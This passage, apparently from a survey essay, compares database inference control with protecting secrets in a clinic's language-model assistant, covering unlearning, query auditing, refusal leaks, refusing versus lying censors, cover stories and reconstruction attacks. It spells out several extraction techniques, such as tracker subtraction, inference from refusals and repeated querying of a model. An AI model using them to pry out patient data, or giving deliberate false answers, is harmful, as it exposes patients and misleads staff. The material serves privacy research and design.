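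Other results are less worrying. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, collected passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that the models could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the data and trained again. The new models could still complete up to 40 per cent of the passages. When the researchers deleted everything that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could complete about 1 per cent.

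The explanation was usually that near-copies had escaped the filter or that the passage followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. Liu and colleagues found no sign of more creative inference in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Near-copies are still a serious problem for a clinic, because staff copy the same sentence from a note into a referral letter and then into an insurance claim.

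*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, by asking for a year that they could find only by first working out which person was meant. Most models did little better than guessing. The ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and larger models may do better. The task is easier when a model can write out its reasoning and take one step at a time. A user can also take the steps separately. The clerk can ask which patients have lithium tests, then ask what lithium is for, and draw the conclusion herself.

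### Complementary deletion, and where the comparison ends

The equivalent of complementary suppression is to remove the supporting facts too. Researchers have mostly studied this for "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove particular facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues (2024) call unlearning "deep" if nobody can use a given set of rules to deduce the fact from what the model retains. They also define a minimal version, which keeps as many other facts as possible. This is close to the statistical office's problem, with facts in place of cells and rules in place of totals.

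*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep a removed fact from being inferred from the facts that remain. If a model no longer holds the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still holds the fact that Arthur is the father of both, the first fact is easy to recover. The method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target, gives each fact a weight, and removes the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain it found. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut, and Fischetti and Salazar used the same theory for two-dimensional tables.

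Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, with two models and five unlearning techniques. One technique gave these results, where a score of 0 means that the supporting chains are as strong as before and 1 means that they are broken:

| Facts removed | Chains broken: Qwen | Chains broken: Gemma | Nearby answers unchanged: Qwen | Nearby answers unchanged: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
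| Target only | 0.56 | 0.39 | 95% | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 1.00 | 61% | 20% |
| Target and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.58 | 89% | 84% |

Removing all the supporting facts changed most of the Gemma model's answers to related questions. The smallest cut avoided most of that damage but left many chains usable. It also worked less well as the number of target facts grew. Averaged over the five techniques, Qwen's score fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200.

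Part of the difficulty is that the method can cut only the chains it finds. On Gemma, the search ended with 1,376 valid chains, while a separate map of the books' characters and relationships yielded 2,794. A statistical office does not have this problem with a single table. It calculated the totals itself, so it knows every equation and can prove how far an outsider can narrow the range of a withheld value. In a collection of text, facts support each other through medical knowledge, habit and coincidence, often only with some probability, and no one can list all the ways the remaining documents might point to a deleted one. The clinic can test whether its model reveals a diagnosis, but passing the test does not prove that the diagnosis is safe.

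The clinic also has less freedom than the office in what it removes. The office can blank a harmless cell because no particular reader is entitled to it, but the clerk's access level covers the lithium charges, and she needs them to send the bills.

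## Query auditing, and why a refusal can disclose the secret

A clinic whose staff type their own questions can't check every answer in advance, the way a statistical office checks its tables before publishing them. It can, however, log past questions and answers and test each new question against the log, which database researchers call query auditing. The auditor refuses a question only when its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal something secret.

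Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* distinguishes offline from online auditing. An offline auditor receives a finished list of queries with their true answers and works out whether they have already revealed something forbidden, as a hospital might want to know after a complaint. An online auditor receives queries one at a time and has to decide, before each answer, whether giving it would cause a breach. It is unsafe for an online auditor to calculate each new answer, run the offline check on the extended list, and refuse if the check finds a breach, because the refusals themselves can leak information.

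### Audit Expert

Chin and Ozsoyoglu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, showed how an auditor can condense all the sums a database has released into a store of limited size and check new queries against it. Their system, Audit Expert, treats each released sum as an equation. Shieh and Lin (1999), in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases*, illustrate it with four students whose scores are confidential:

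| Student | Gender | Home | Department | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | New York | Computer science | 82 |
| 2 | M | Washington | Mechanical engineering | 75 |
| 3 | M | Washington | Computer science | 71 |
| 4 | F | New York | Computer science | 83 |

The auditor writes each query as a row of four entries, with a 1 for every student whose score the sum includes and a 0 for the others. Suppose a user makes these requests in order:

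| Request | Row | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Total for New York | 1 0 0 1 | Answer: 165 |
| Total for computer science | 1 0 1 1 | Refuse |
| Total for men | 0 1 1 0 | Answer: 146 |
| Total for everyone | 1 1 1 1 | Answer: 311 |

The auditor refuses the computer science total because subtracting the New York row from its row leaves 0 0 1 0, which is student 3 alone. The total would have been 236, so the user could have subtracted 165 to get student 3's value, 71. The total for everyone is safe because its row is the sum of the two rows already in the store. The user could have added 165 and 146 himself, and the auditor has nothing new to record.

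To catch longer combinations, the auditor adds, subtracts and rescales rows, as an attacker would, until each row begins with a 1 in a column where all the other rows have a 0. This procedure is called Gauss-Jordan elimination. *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases* (Deng, 2010) explains that some combination of the released sums isolates one person's record exactly when the reduced matrix contains a row with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. Any combination of two or more reduced rows has a non-zero entry in the leading column of each, so it involves at least two people. A combination that isolates one person can therefore use only one row, and that row must already isolate the person.

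The test stops the tracker attack on Dodd's salary. It also stops Dobkin and colleagues' attack with rows and columns. The auditor answers the first four sums, which are harmless together, and refuses the fifth.

For a database of *n* records, the store never needs more than *n* − 1 rows, because *n* independent sums would let the user solve for every value. According to Deng, adding a query takes work proportional to *n*². Chin and Ozsoyoglu had small databases in mind, but a computer can now do the roughly 100 million simple steps needed for 10,000 patients in well under a second.

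Auditing is harder when records change. A user who asks for the men's average before and after a new man joins can calculate the newcomer's score from the two averages if he knows how many men there are. The auditor catches this if it adds a column for the newcomer. But it also has to keep the columns of people who have left. Suppose it releases the total for three students, then deletes student 1's column when that student leaves. The stored row now looks like a total for students 2 and 3. If someone asks for that total, the auditor answers because it treats the total as already released, and the difference between the two totals is student 1's score. Deletion can also cause false alarms. If the released total covered only students 1 and 2, the shortened row seems to reveal student 2's score, which is still safe.

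Such a matrix would grow without limit in a clinic where records change every day. Shieh and Lin found that the auditor can safely discard a departed person's column only when everyone linked to that person through a chain of shared queries has also left.

### Leaking through refusals

Audit Expert handles only sums. When a database also gives other statistics, such as the largest value in a group, auditors usually have to look at the data to decide whether an answer is safe. Shmatikov and Deng both use an example devised by Kobbi Nissim to show the problem this causes.

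Three people receive bonuses, and a user asks for the total. The answer is 15. He then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor calculates it and checks whether it would reveal anyone's bonus. There are three possibilities:

- The largest is more than 5. If it is 7, say, any of the three people could have it, and the other two could split the remaining 8 in many ways. Nobody's bonus is certain, so the auditor answers.
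- The largest is less than 5. This cannot happen, since three such numbers do not add up to 15.
- The largest is exactly 5. Then all three bonuses must be 5, so the auditor refuses.

The auditor refuses in only one case, so a user who knows how it works can infer all three bonuses from the refusal.

Three equal bonuses are unusual, but Deng shows that the leak also occurs with unequal values and a single type of query. The user asks for the highest salary among four people and learns that it is 10. He then asks for the highest among the first three. If the true answer is below 10, giving it would reveal that the fourth person earns 10, so the auditor refuses, and the refusal reveals the same thing. If the auditor answers "10" again, the user drops the third person and asks about the first two.

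This attack works on a large scale. Assume that all salaries are different and that each of the four people is equally likely to be the top earner. The user then learns a salary half the time, when the top earner is the third or fourth person. In a company of 1,000 people he can form 250 groups of four, so he can expect to learn about 125 exact salaries, all from refusals. In his Stanford doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi writes that earlier work had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of the auditors it had proposed to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

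A refusal can also leak part of a secret, and a later answer can reveal the rest. In another of Nissim's examples, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone narrow a value down to a range of width 1. A user first asks for the sum of *d*₁ and *d*₂, and the auditor refuses. He concludes that both values are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100, since the auditor would have answered if the sum had left a wider range. He then asks for *d*₂ + *d*₃ and gets 50. That rules out the high values, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are between 0 and 1, and *d*₃ is between 49 and 50. The auditor failed to account for its own refusal when it checked the second query.

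These leaks work the same way as the two error messages that let the clerk learn whether a file existed. In both cases the system withholds the content, but whether it refuses depends on that content.

### Refusals that the user could have predicted

In 2005, Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy they called simulatable auditing. An auditor is simulatable if someone could reproduce its decision to answer or refuse using only the earlier queries, their answers and the new query. The auditor may look up the true answer only after deciding to give it. The user already has everything that went into the decision, so a refusal cannot tell him anything new about the data.

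The auditor can decide without looking at the actual values by considering every set of values that fits the answers so far. It refuses if the new answer would cause a breach for any of them. Once the user knows that three bonuses total 15, they could be 5, 5 and 5, in which case giving the largest value would reveal all three. The auditor therefore refuses to give the largest value whatever the bonuses are. The user could have predicted this refusal, so he still knows only that the bonuses add up to 15.

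The auditor also refuses some harmless questions. If the real bonuses are 7, 5 and 3, an answer of 7 would expose nobody, but the auditor still withholds it.

The same rule defeats the attack on salaries. After answering "10" for the group of four, the auditor always refuses to give the highest salary among the first three, because an answer below 10 would reveal that the fourth person earns 10. It can still give the highest salary among the first two. If that is 10, either of them may be the top earner, and if it is lower, the top earner may be the third or the fourth person. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that this approach works for maximum queries in general, as long as a breach is defined as someone learning a value exactly.

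Audit Expert is already simulatable. Its matrix records which people each sum covers but not their scores, so a user can keep a copy and predict every refusal. This assumes the user knows who is in each group. If a clerk asks for the total charges of all patients with schizophrenia and the auditor refuses because there is only one, the clerk learns how many there are. When group membership is the secret, as it often is in a clinic, even a refusal based only on the matrix reveals something about it.

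Exact disclosure is also a weak definition of a breach, because an auditor that uses it lets a user narrow a salary down to between 9.99 and 10. The definition can also be too strict, especially for yes-or-no data such as whether a patient has a diagnosis. Any count might equal the size of the group, which would reveal that everyone in the group has the diagnosis. A simulatable auditor has to allow for that possibility, so it would refuse every count. Shmatikov notes that this seems to call for an auditor that considers the actual values, but such an auditor is open to attacks through its refusals.

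Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim therefore added a definition based on probability. Before any queries, the user has some idea of how likely it is that a person's value *x* lies in a small interval *I*. The answers should leave that probability nearly unchanged, which means that the ratio

P(*x* in *I*, given the answers) / P(*x* in *I*)

should stay close to 1 for every person and every such interval. An organisation might require it to stay between 0.8 and 1.25, for example. If the user started with a 10 per cent chance that Dodd earns between $15,000 and $16,000, he should still have a chance of between 8 and 12.5 per cent after all his questions.

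An auditor can test this without looking at the real data. It generates many random databases that fit the earlier answers, computes the new answer from each, and checks how far that answer would shift the probabilities. If too many of them lead to a large shift, it refuses. A very unlikely outcome, such as a whole ward with the same diagnosis, no longer forces it to refuse everything. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed how to audit sums under this definition. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) presents efficient auditors for maximum queries and for mixtures of maximum and minimum queries.

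There is another way to deal with leaking refusals. Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*, calculate everything that a refusal reveals and carry it forward, together with the answers, into the check on each later query. Their method covers sums, maxima, minima and deviations in the same database. In the example with values between 0 and 100, such an auditor would record that *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both very low or both very high, and would see that the answer 50 settles which. A record of past leaks does not undo a refusal that reveals everything at once, though, as in the case of the three bonuses. (An auditor could also lie instead of refusing, which raises problems of its own.)

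### The price of auditing

Checking sums of ordinary numbers is easy, but small changes make the problem much harder. Shmatikov gives an example with yes-or-no values. Suppose four patients, W, X, Y and Z, either have a diagnosis or do not, and a user obtains three counts:

- Exactly one of W, X and Y has it.
- Exactly one of Y and Z has it.
- Exactly one of X and Z has it.

Audit Expert detects no disclosure, because the equations would have infinitely many solutions if the values could be any numbers. But each patient either has the diagnosis or does not. If Z did not have it, X and Y both would, which contradicts the first count. The user can therefore work out that Z and W have the diagnosis and X and Y do not.

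Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan found this problem intractable in general, meaning that there is very probably no fast method that can always determine whether a set of counts reveals somebody's value. They also offered a cautious test, which Shmatikov presents. It pairs each patient who has the diagnosis with one who does not and who appears in exactly the same queries. Swapping their diagnoses would leave every count unchanged, so nobody can tell from the counts which of them has it. If every patient has such a partner, the counts are safe. The test sometimes rejects safe counts, and because it uses the real diagnoses, refusals based on it can leak information about them. Similarly, Chin proved in 1986 that auditing a database that answers both sums and maxima is NP-hard.

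Even when users can ask only for sums, and each query is easy to check, the auditor cannot easily decide which queries to answer. Once it has given the total for New York, it can never give the total for computer science, even if a later user has a better use for it. Chin and Ozsoyoglu showed that choosing queries to release as much information as possible without a breach is NP-complete, so this problem is also very probably intractable for large databases.

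The number of useful questions an auditor refuses depends on the size of the database. Nabar and colleagues analysed this for sums and found that an auditor can answer most queries on a large database. This is partly because it can answer at most *n* − 1 independent sums about *n* people. The limit is three for a database of four students and 9,999 for one of 10,000 patients, and a research team may never ask that many. An assistant that thousands of employees use every day could reach its limit quickly, and after that it could give only totals that users can already work out from earlier ones.

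This allowance has to cover all users together if they might share what they learn. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* treats colluding analysts as a single analyst, and an auditor can do the same by keeping one log for everyone. But then each person's questions limit what the others can ask, and a careless or malicious user could use up the allowance with thousands of pointless sums. Separate logs would avoid this, but colluding users could then split a tracker attack between them.

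An organisation can reduce the time and storage that auditing needs by deciding in advance which sums it will release. According to *Towards a Practical Auditing Method for the Prevention of Statistical Database Compromise*, Audit Expert needs much less of both in this static mode and becomes suitable for large databases. Much like the statistical office, the organisation then offers users only a fixed list of sums. For databases that let users choose their own questions, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* (2009) says that existing auditors need a lot of time and storage, and excessive amounts when they must prevent users from narrowing a value down to a small range.

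### Requirements for an auditor of free text

All these auditors deal with numbers in a table. An assistant that answers in sentences would need an auditor that does the same job for language, and the work on databases implies four requirements for it:

1. It must take account of the whole history of answers, including those given to other users.
2. It must have a model of what the user already knows.
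3. It must have a procedure for deciding what follows from what.
4. Its decision to answer or refuse must not depend on the secret.

Past answers are harder to record for a language model than for a database. A sum adds one row to a matrix, but a paragraph about a patient's bill may mention a date, a drug, a department and a doctor's name, any of which may matter later. The log must also carry over between conversations and cover everyone at the same access level, but not everyone in the clinic. A doctor can be given a psychiatric diagnosis that is hidden from the clerk, and if the auditor treated that diagnosis as already known to the clerk, it would no longer protect it. So for each secret, the auditor must pool the answers given to all users who are not allowed to know it.

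Logs don't record what a user already knew, so auditors have to assume it. Audit Expert assumes that users know nothing about individual values, and the probabilistic auditors assume a particular distribution. *Epistemic Privacy* (2008), which deals with offline auditing, makes the assumption part of its definition of privacy. An answer is harmless if it could not make any user whose prior knowledge fits the stated assumptions more confident of the sensitive fact. Making a user less confident does not count as a breach. If the sensitive fact is that Mr X has schizophrenia, then telling a researcher that he does not have it is harmless by this standard, although Adam and Wortmann would call it a partial compromise.

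The clinic has to decide what the auditor should assume the clerk already knows. If the auditor assumes too little, it may let her learn that the ten o'clock hour on Thursdays is for HIV treatment when she already knows who comes at that time. If it assumes that she may know every patient's timetable, it must refuse every question about what an appointment slot is for, even from a new clerk who has never seen the timetable.

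Even with a full history and reasonable assumptions, the auditor has to work out what they imply. Elimination does this completely for sums, but the problem is already intractable for yes-or-no counts, and no comparable method exists for English. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide in every case whether one statement of ordinary formal logic follows from others. Many inferences that matter in a clinic are also only probable, such as inferring bipolar disorder from lithium tests. A language model can estimate what a reader would conclude, perhaps well, but it can miss a combination of facts that reveals the secret, and the auditor then wrongly allows the answer.

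An assistant can easily violate the fourth requirement while appearing discreet. Suppose the clerk asks whether Mr X takes lithium. If the assistant reads the chart, says "no" for patients who do not take it and declines to answer for those who do, the clerk can infer from a refusal that Mr X takes lithium. The assistant would have to decline for every patient, in the same words and after the same delay, since a longer apology or a slower reply can reveal just as much. The simplest way to ensure this is to decide whether to answer before the system fetches the chart.

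That order of events is impossible if the model learned the charts in training. Its weights already depend on the secret, so its choice between answering and refusing may too, and nobody can rule this out by reading its instructions. The auditor would have to be a separate program or model that had never seen the restricted data.

No one appears to have published an auditor for a language model that meets all four requirements. The small model that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained in 2025 to recognise unsafe sequences of database questions comes closer than most, because it uses only the questions and a confidentiality rule, and an auditor limited to those can satisfy the fourth requirement. But its checks covered only the history it was given, and it missed some of the sequences that leak by subtraction. Audit Expert would catch every such sequence that isolates a record through sums alone.

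For totals, an organisation can leave the auditing to a conventional program instead of the language model. The model translates a request into a database query, and the auditor, placed between the model and the table, decides whether to run it. If the university used this design for its payroll assistant, with one log for all users, a user could get the women's total on Monday but not the total without Dodd on Tuesday, however he or a colleague phrased the request. The guarantee would cover only what passes through the auditor. If the assistant could also search the university's email and found a message about Dodd's pay rise, the auditor's matrix would not include it.

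## Refusing, lying and cover stories

An auditor refuses to answer a question it finds dangerous. A system could instead give a false answer, and database research called controlled query evaluation has compared the two approaches. This research mostly deals with facts that are true or false, such as whether Mr X has schizophrenia, rather than with totals.

Biskup and Weibert, in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, trace the idea to two groups. Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet studied refusals in *Answering Queries without Revealing Secrets* (1983), and Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian studied lies in 1995. Biskup then began comparing the methods, and in 2002 he and Bonatti brought refusals, lies and a mixture of both into one framework in *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*.

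### The censor and its log

A program called a censor stands between the user and the database. It has a list of secrets and keeps a log of what the user is assumed to know, which starts with general background knowledge. For each question, the censor

1. looks up the true answer,
2. checks whether that answer and the log together imply a secret,
3. gives the true answer if they do not, and otherwise refuses or lies, and
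4. adds any answer it gave, true or false, to the log.

Keeping a secret usually means preventing the user from learning that a statement is true. In Biskup and Weibert's example, a database must hide a job applicant's terminal disease if she has one, but it may reveal that she is healthy if she is.

The censor succeeds if no series of questions lets the user be certain that a secret on the list is true. For any series of questions and any such secret, there must be another possible database that would have produced the same answers but in which the secret is false. This must hold even if the user knows which statements are on the list and how the censor works.

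### Why a lying censor must protect more than its secrets

Suppose the clerk must not learn that Mr X has schizophrenia, or that he has bipolar disorder. In fact he has schizophrenia. The clerk asks three questions, and two lying censors deal with them differently:

| Question | Truth | Censor that protects each diagnosis separately | Censor that also protects "one or the other" |
|---|---|---|---|
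| Does he have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does he have schizophrenia? | Yes | No | No |
| Does he have bipolar disorder? | No | No safe answer | No |

The first censor truthfully says that Mr X has one of the two illnesses, because that doesn't tell the clerk which. It then lies by saying he doesn't have schizophrenia. From these two answers, the clerk can infer that he has bipolar disorder, which is also on the list. If she asks about that, "yes" confirms a listed secret, though a false one, and "no" contradicts the earlier answers and shows her that the system has lied.

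Biskup, Seiler and Weibert call such cases "hopeless situations" in *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-free View Updates*. To avoid them, a lying censor must also protect the statement *D* that at least one secret on its list is true. The censor lies whenever the log and the true answer together imply *D*, so the second censor lies at the first question. It gives the same three answers it would give about a patient with neither illness.

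The censor may have to lie about more than the individual secrets. If the list includes the diagnoses of all the clinic's patients, *D* is the statement that at least one patient has one of these illnesses, and the censor has to deny even that. A clerk at a psychiatric clinic already knows that *D* is true, so her log implies *D* before she asks anything, and the censor has no safe answer to any question.

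Lying also fails when both possible answers are secret and the user knows it. For example, an employer should perhaps not learn an applicant's sex. If the database always lied about it, the employer could reverse the answer to learn the truth.

### Refusing when the truth is harmless

A censor that refuses queries can reveal secrets through its refusals, just as an auditor can. To prevent this, Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* requires the censor to refuse if either the true answer or its opposite would imply a secret. As with simulatable auditing, the censor then withholds some harmless answers, such as confirming that a healthy patient is healthy.

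In return, the refusing censor does not have to protect *D*. It can truthfully tell the clerk that Mr X has one of the two illnesses and refuse to say which. If the clinic doesn't want her to know even that, it has to add "one or the other" to the list.

Real records have gaps, so the true answer to a query may also be "unknown". *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) sets out the censor's choices in a series of decision tables. Where only "yes" would be harmful, the refusing censor returns "no" when that is true and refuses when the answer is "yes" or "unknown". A clerk who gets a refusal can't be certain that Mr X is ill, because his record may be blank.

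She may still be nearly certain that the patient has schizophrenia, because the guarantee requires only that the innocent explanation is possible, however unlikely. If one patient in 100 has schizophrenia and one record in 1,000 is blank, about ten out of eleven refusals concern patients with schizophrenia. Under a definition based on probability, like the one Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim used for auditors, this would be a serious breach, which the model can avoid by refusing for every patient.

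### Which method tells the user more

Whether refusing or lying is better depends on whether users know which facts are on the secret list. Biskup found in 2000 that refusing is better if they don't. They can then infer less from a refusal, so the censor needs fewer extra refusals to cover the real ones, while a lying censor still has to protect *D*.

If users do know the list, neither method is always better. But in 2001 Biskup and Bonatti found that, under fairly natural assumptions, the two convey exactly the same information. For example, if both censors protect *D*, and "yes" to some question would imply it, the refusing censor refuses and the lying censor says "no", whatever the truth is. A clerk who knows the list and the method can work this out, and she learns as little from the "no" as from the refusal, but a clerk who doesn't work it out believes the "no", which may be false.

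A censor can also combine lying and refusing. It lies when the true answer is unsafe but a false one is safe, and refuses only when no answer is safe. Because it can refuse, it does not need to protect *D*. It can also answer more questions truthfully than a censor that only lies or only refuses.

More recently, *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) describes a censor that answers honestly for as long as possible, a property that researchers call the "longest honeymoon". It works on databases that come with general rules, such as "every psychiatrist is a doctor". Suppose the clerk may learn who comes on Thursdays at ten, or that the clinic reserves that hour for HIV treatment, but not both. A censor designed in advance would always have to hide the same one of these facts. This censor answers whichever question the clerk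 asks first and withholds the other answer.

This assumes that users ask their most important questions first. If the clerk asks out of curiosity what the hour is for, she can no longer get the names of the patients she has to phone. Bonatti and colleagues suggest treating several users as one, but then a coworker's curiosity could also stop her from getting the names. The method is practical for yes-or-no questions when the rules are written in a simple language, because a program can rewrite each question as an ordinary database query. Questions that ask for a list of answers are intractable in general, although some versions of the method avoid this for simpler questions.

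### Cover stories in the data

A lie is harder to keep up when users can change the data as well as read it. Suppose Mr X has a psychiatric appointment on Tuesday at ten, which the clerk is not allowed to know about, and the calendar does not allow a patient two bookings at the same time. The clerk tries to book him a blood test for that hour. If the calendar rejects the booking, she learns that he has another appointment. The censor that Biskup and colleagues designed for such cases would keep the appointment secret by telling her that the booking had succeeded, but it would leave the calendar unchanged, so Mr X would have no blood test booked.

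Designers of military databases dealt with the same conflict by storing both versions, a technique called polyinstantiation. Sandhu and Jajodia, in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, illustrate it with a starship:

| Level | Ship | Objective | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Enterprise | Exploration | Talos |
| Secret | Enterprise | Spying | Rigel |

Users without clearance see only the first row, which serves as a cover story. Users cleared to Secret see both.

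Such pairs can also arise by accident. A user without clearance might enter a destination for a ship that already has a secret one. Rejecting the entry reveals that the secret exists, and overwriting the secret value destroys it. If the database keeps both, a cleared user can't tell whether someone planned a cover story or the records are just inconsistent.

The confusion grows with the number of fields. With two objectives and two destinations, the table may hold one unclassified row for the Enterprise and three secret ones, and it is unclear which of the three describes the real mission. Updates can also be ambiguous if an unclassified row and a secret row both give the objective as "Exploration" and an unclassified user changes it to "Mining". The secret row should change too if its objective is unclassified information, but not if someone entered it as a secret. Two tables with identical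 values can therefore update differently, depending on each value's label.

Sandhu and Jajodia allow a second version only when a user who can see both asks for it, and only one row per ship at each level. *Cover Story Management* (2014) still calls polyinstantiation ambiguous and proposes another way to represent cover stories.

*Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1991) avoids the false entry by adding a special value, "restricted". A user cleared to Secret first logs in at the unclassified level and marks the destination as restricted, then enters "Rigel" at the secret level. Unclassified users can no longer enter a destination, and they can infer that the real one is classified, but not what it is. In the clinic, a doctor could mark Tuesday at ten as unavailable in the clerk's calendar before entering the psychiatric appointment. The calendar would then reject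 the blood test for a true reason, and Mr X would get his test at another time.

### What an honest model can do

Lying has one practical advantage over refusing. Models do not refuse reliably, so a user who asks the same forbidden question a thousand times may get an answer once, and that answer will stand out among the refusals. If the model lies instead, the user has to work out which of its answers is true.

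But false answers can harm patients. Suppose a patient who takes lithium phones a clinic to ask whether he can take ibuprofen, which can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. The clerk asks the assistant whether he takes lithium, it falsely says no, and she passes that on. If it had declined to answer, she would have asked a doctor. Biskup and Weibert argue similarly for refusals because doctors and nurses need reliable information when they choose a medicine. Lies are also hard to maintain, because the assistant would have to keep them consistent across every conversation, letter and invoice, and a single contradiction could expose them.

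The published rules for two major families of models also favour withholding information over lying. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. This rule covers white lies and true statements chosen to mislead. Claude may decline to share information, including a business's instructions and which company's model a product runs on, but it should not deny being Claude. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

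OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's formal framework for how its models behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). By default, it prohibits models from misleading users, either by making false statements or by withholding something that would change the user's understanding, but confidentiality can override the duty to disclose. If a user probes for privileged information, the model should refuse without confirming or denying what that information contains.

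Under either set of rules, the clinic's assistant may decline to say whether Mr X takes lithium, but it should not say that he takes none when he does. Cover stories are less clear-cut, because who is deceiving the clerk depends on what the model can see. Suppose a doctor has entered "physiotherapy" in the clerk's calendar as a cover story. If the model can see only that entry and repeats it, the doctor is deceiving the clerk. If the model can also see the true entry and still gives her the false one, the model is deceiving her.

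The remaining option is a refusal that neither confirms nor denies. American officials call this a Glomar response, after a CIA salvage ship that the agency refused to discuss in the 1970s. The clinic's assistant might say, "I can't discuss psychiatric treatment. That applies to every patient, whether or not they have had any." This is true whatever the chart contains, and the assistant can say it without looking at the chart. It does not have to remember earlier lies, and the clerk knows to ask someone else. The refusal is also safe with users who know the rules, which matters because companies now publish them. OpenAI, for instance, commits to being open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour.

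As with the question about lithium, the reply protects patients only if the assistant gives it for every patient. The assistant can then never tell the clerk that a patient has had no psychiatric treatment, although that would often be harmless and sometimes useful.

The organisation also has to choose the forbidden topic carefully. If a company's assistant declines to discuss "Project Heron" but says it has never heard of "Project Finch", it has confirmed that Heron exists. To avoid this, it would have to give the same reply about any unannounced project, including ones the user has just made up. Even then, refusing would not hide indirect clues, such as the charges for lithium tests.

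Uniform refusals also work much better for single facts than for statistics. If the clinic neither confirmed nor denied any count that might expose a patient, its researchers would have little usable data. They could still use approximate counts, and the system would not be lying if it labeled the counts as approximate.

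## Adding noise: differential privacy and what it does not cover

An approximate count protects a patient only if nobody can recover the exact count from it. In 1980, Denning rejected adding a fresh random amount to every answer because a user can repeat the question and average out the errors. By 2006, researchers had worked out how large the errors need to be and how many questions a system can safely answer.

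### Answers from random samples

In Denning's own method, the system includes each matching record in the sample with a fixed probability *p* and scales up the result. For a count of *n* records, the typical relative error is

√((1 − *p*) / (*np*)).

With *p* = 0.5, a count of 100 patients is typically off by 10 per cent and a count of 10,000 by 1 per cent, so counts of large groups are fairly accurate.

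Trackers stop working because they subtract one large total from another, and the errors in those totals are much bigger than one person's value. Denning tested this on simulated databases with a *p* of almost 0.94. Although this left out few records, the trackers' estimates of one person's value were wrong by about 440 to 590 per cent on average.

A user can still average out the errors by asking the same question in many forms, for example by adding a group he knows is empty, such as pregnant men. Denning calculated that with *p* = 0.5, the user would need more than 450 versions to determine a count of 30 exactly, and more than 1,500 for a count of 100. She thought this would stop someone working by hand but perhaps not someone with a computer, and a language model could now write all the versions for him.

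### The reconstruction theorem

Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, asked how much error any such system needs. Suppose each of *n* patients either has a diagnosis or does not. An attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people in various groups have it. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the two main results:

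- If the attacker asks about every possible group, and every answer is within α*n* of the truth, he can reconstruct the diagnoses of all but 4α*n* patients.
- If the errors are well below √*n*, he can reconstruct nearly all the diagnoses from a number of random groups that is only proportional to *n*.

If every answer is within α*n* of the truth, with α at most 0.05, the exhaustive attack recovers at least 80 per cent of the diagnoses. The attacker looks for any list of diagnoses that fits every answer to within α*n*, and such a list can be wrong about at most 4α*n* patients. To see why, suppose a list is wrong about more than 4α*n*. Then it either misses more than 2α*n* patients who are ill or includes more than 2α*n* who are well. The attacker asked about every group of patients, including this one. The list's count for the group is more than 2α*n* from the truth, and the answer is at most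 α*n* from the truth, so the count is more than α*n* from the answer and the list does not fit.

That attack takes 2ⁿ questions, so it is feasible only for tiny databases. The faster attack uses linear programming, like the attacks on suppressed tables. For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, so a hospital that answers tens of thousands of random counts to within a few patients reveals almost every diagnosis.

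These attacks depend only on the size of the errors, so they work equally well against rounding, sampling and added noise. Cohen and colleagues quote a textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy." To protect privacy, a hospital therefore has to accept larger errors or answer fewer questions.

But large errors alone do not guarantee privacy. A hospital could delete a random half of its records and answer queries from the rest. Nobody could then reconstruct 75 per cent of the diagnoses, but the answers might still reveal everything about the patients whose records remained.

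Such attacks also work in practice. Cohen and colleagues report that members of their group reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a larger reconstruction, which led it to adopt differential privacy for data from the 2020 census.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised way of answering, *M*, is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

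P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*).

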